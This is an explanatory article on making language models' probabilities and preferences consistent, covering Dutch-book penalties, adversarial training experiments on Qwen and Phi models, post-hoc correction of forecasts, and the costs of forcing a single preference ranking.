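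The last penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain the model's investments. For example, the agent that bought (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) might be buying tickets, where the first good pays a dollar if it rains and the second pays a dollar if it stays dry. The agent then buys four rain tickets when they cost twice as much as dry tickets, but only two when they cost half as much. No fixed belief about the weather can explain both purchases if the utility function values each extra dollar no more than the last. To compute E, the software multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a factor and lowers the factor until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens when the payoff of 4 shrinks to 2, so E and the penalty are both 0.5. The CCEI for the same purchases is 0.8, so the budget penalty is only 0.2.

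Andrews suggests using a second model to search for problems on which the first one fails. Training could also target framing effects by including the same problem in several wordings and penalizing answers that differ. Andrews and Sarkar add that the sure profit is an exact score for a whole group of answers, so it may give a less noisy training signal than a learned reward. Neither paper includes a model trained this way.

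A model's preferences can fit a utility function no matter what that function rewards. A model that always prefers more deaths to fewer has perfectly transitive preferences. A model that spends half of every budget on each of two goods scores a CCEI of 1, because its purchases maximize the product of the two amounts. It would get the same score whether the goods were medicine and bandages or medicine and fireworks. Andrews accepts that a coherent model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible", and presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

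The strictest penalty could also remove reasonable caution. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins. If they had a single probability for drawing red from the second urn, it would have to be below 50% to explain their choice when red wins and above 50% to explain their choice when black wins. The penalty would count this as a violation, although Andrews notes that some might want an AI system to prefer known risks when it faces real uncertainty. Weaker sets of axioms allow this preference.

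### Training against an adversary

Dragonevskiy tested a related idea on small models. The planned first measurement showed too little inconsistency to justify continuing. Dragonevskiy then wrote new success criteria and trained a model to reduce the larger mismatches found later, between question formats and between claims and their negations.

During training, a program computes the most profitable bet against the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two question formats. The training penalizes the model by the amount of the profit. The model learns to answer factual questions at the same time.

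In the first experiment, on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent at the expense of the truth, answering simple chained questions no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a 50% chance, so the probabilities of a claim and its negation always added up to 100%. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

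Dragonevskiy then added a penalty of (p − t)², where p is the model's probability and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The table shows averages over ten runs with the adversary and ten without it.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure profit between formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
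| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The new version met every criterion Dragonevskiy had set, and eight of the ten runs stayed stable, which was the minimum required. On its own, the penalty for wrong probabilities cut the profit from negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats. The adversary therefore explains the improvement between formats but only part of the improvement on negations.

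The method was less reliable on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. It eliminated the profit from negations but narrowly missed its target for the profit between formats, and accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Four further runs with adjusted settings avoided this drop, but that is too few to show that the new settings prevent it. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini, the method roughly halved the profit between formats, and five of six runs were stable.

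Some checks failed, and others have not been done. Most of the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions. Dragonevskiy tried one new way of phrasing a negation, but had not kept the original trained Qwen models, so could run the full comparison only on Phi-3.5. With the new phrasing, the profit rose from almost zero to 0.0052, still far below the 0.126 for the version without the adversary, so most of the gain carried over. Nobody has tested the method on ordinary free text. Dragonevskiy set the criteria in dated private files, without an outside registry, and used language models as simulated referees. The experiments concern only probabilities, so they do not show whether the same training would remove preference cycles.

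Consistency can also be uninformative when there is no adversary. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no inconsistency on the first measurement, but it was also nearly certain of its answer to almost every question, including questions about invented people and objects. A model that gives 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation cannot be Dutch-booked on that pair, even if its choice between them is arbitrary. Likewise, a model that ranks options alphabetically never has cyclic preferences, and neither does one that rates every pair as equal.

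### Correcting the answers afterwards

Software can also correct a model's answers before anyone uses them. One method is to ask each question several times and average the answers. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability and its opposite 50% in one run, and then 40% and 50% in another. Each run allows a Dutch book, but the averages are 50% and 50%, which do not. Averaging helps only when the errors differ from run to run. If the model answers 60% and 50% every time, the averages are just as inconsistent.

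Another method replaces a model's answers with the nearest consistent set. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate who might win an election by at least 1% or by at least 5% of the vote. If a model gives the first a 40% chance and the second a 50% chance, the answers conflict, because anyone who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. The nearest consistent answers are 45% for both.

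This correction always reduces the total squared error of the two forecasts, whatever happens in the election. If the candidate loses, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405, and if the candidate wins by 3%, it falls from 0.61 to 0.505. But one forecast can get worse. If the candidate wins by 10%, the squared error of the larger-margin forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The correction moves both forecasts by the same amount because the inconsistency doesn't show which of the two original answers was the mistake.

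Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by training a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and decide which forecast to adjust. They tested it on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from public datasets. The table compares this model with simpler corrections. Forecasting error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Negative numbers are improvements.

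| Correction | Forecasting error | Answers that should add up to 100% | Answers in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The last two columns show the change in the size of the violations. The untrained language model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so perfect consistency is poor evidence of a better forecast. The trained model made the forecasts more accurate but left some contradictions. When the researchers withheld the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

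Dragonevskiy's results with the nearest-set method were also mixed. On the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when it reconciled claims with their negations, but lowered accuracy by about 3 points when it reconciled two formats of the same question.

These corrections don't change the forecasting model itself, so anyone who can question it directly will get the original answers, which still allow a Dutch book. The software also has to know how the questions are related. In the election example, a trader might buy and sell at the corrected 45% and then ask about a margin of at least 3%. If the model answers 60%, the software has to correct that answer using the prices it has already traded at, so it needs to keep a record of them.

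Researchers can also work with a model's internal representations. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that imposing the rules of probability on these representations produced coherent probability estimates. The paper suggests that models may lose useful information when they write a probability as text. The method does not correct the model's written answers.

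A similar correction for preferences would replace a model's choices with the ranking closest to them. If the model picks A over B in 90% of trials, B over C in 70%, and C over A in 60%, the ranking A, B, C overrules only the weakest of the three preferences. If all three win rates are 75%, three rankings are equally close, and the software has to choose among them arbitrarily. An agent that trades only according to the stored ranking cannot be exploited by a money pump built on the cycle, even though the model behind it would still choose in a circle. According to Andrews, the repairs proposed by Chadwick and colleagues also work by processing a model's outputs.

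### What forcing one ranking can erase

Training an indifferent model to avoid cycles teaches it to pick in a fixed order. This is harmless when the options are interchangeable, like the identical portfolios that Buchanan and Foster offered their models. But when a model compares the value of lives in different countries, the same training could turn a slight association into a stable ranking, which would pass every consistency test.

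A prompt can let the model say that it has no preference, and the wording of that option matters. Mahajan and colleagues offered two such answers, "Equal" and "Depends". If A equals B and B equals C, then A should equal C, but this rule does not apply to "Depends". For example, a person may be unable to choose between a piano and a motorcycle, even when the piano comes with a dollar. If software records both answers as "Equal", the piano must be worth the same with or without the dollar, which contradicts the person's preference for more money. Training that penalizes inconsistency would then penalize a reasonable set of answers.

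A single ranking can also hide disagreement between people. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating a model's preferences as one function risks averaging over the different orderings that different users would endorse. Suppose 60% of users rank three holidays A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A model trained toward the majority ranking would be perfectly consistent, but it would recommend A first, which 40% of users rank last.

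Pairwise training data may not reveal that there are two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two options cannot identify the different kinds of people who made them, and that researchers need rankings of three or more. In the holiday example, asking each user to rank all three options would show that everyone puts B in the middle, while some users put A first and others put C first.

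Cycles can also come from combining several goals, as when a judge scores answers on both accuracy and style. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that standard preference training handles such cycles poorly because it fits a single ranking to all the answers. The paper proposes a training target that remains well defined when the judge's preferences on several objectives are intransitive, and uses it to fine-tune language models.

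Developers could instead require consistency only within a single user's instructions. Like Andrews's advice to test each role separately, this would let a model give a cautious saver and a risk-taker different advice while staying consistent with each. An agent that books holidays needs to keep to one ranking for the person who is paying. It has to learn that ranking by asking the person questions, and a short interview like the one in Project Deal may not be enough.
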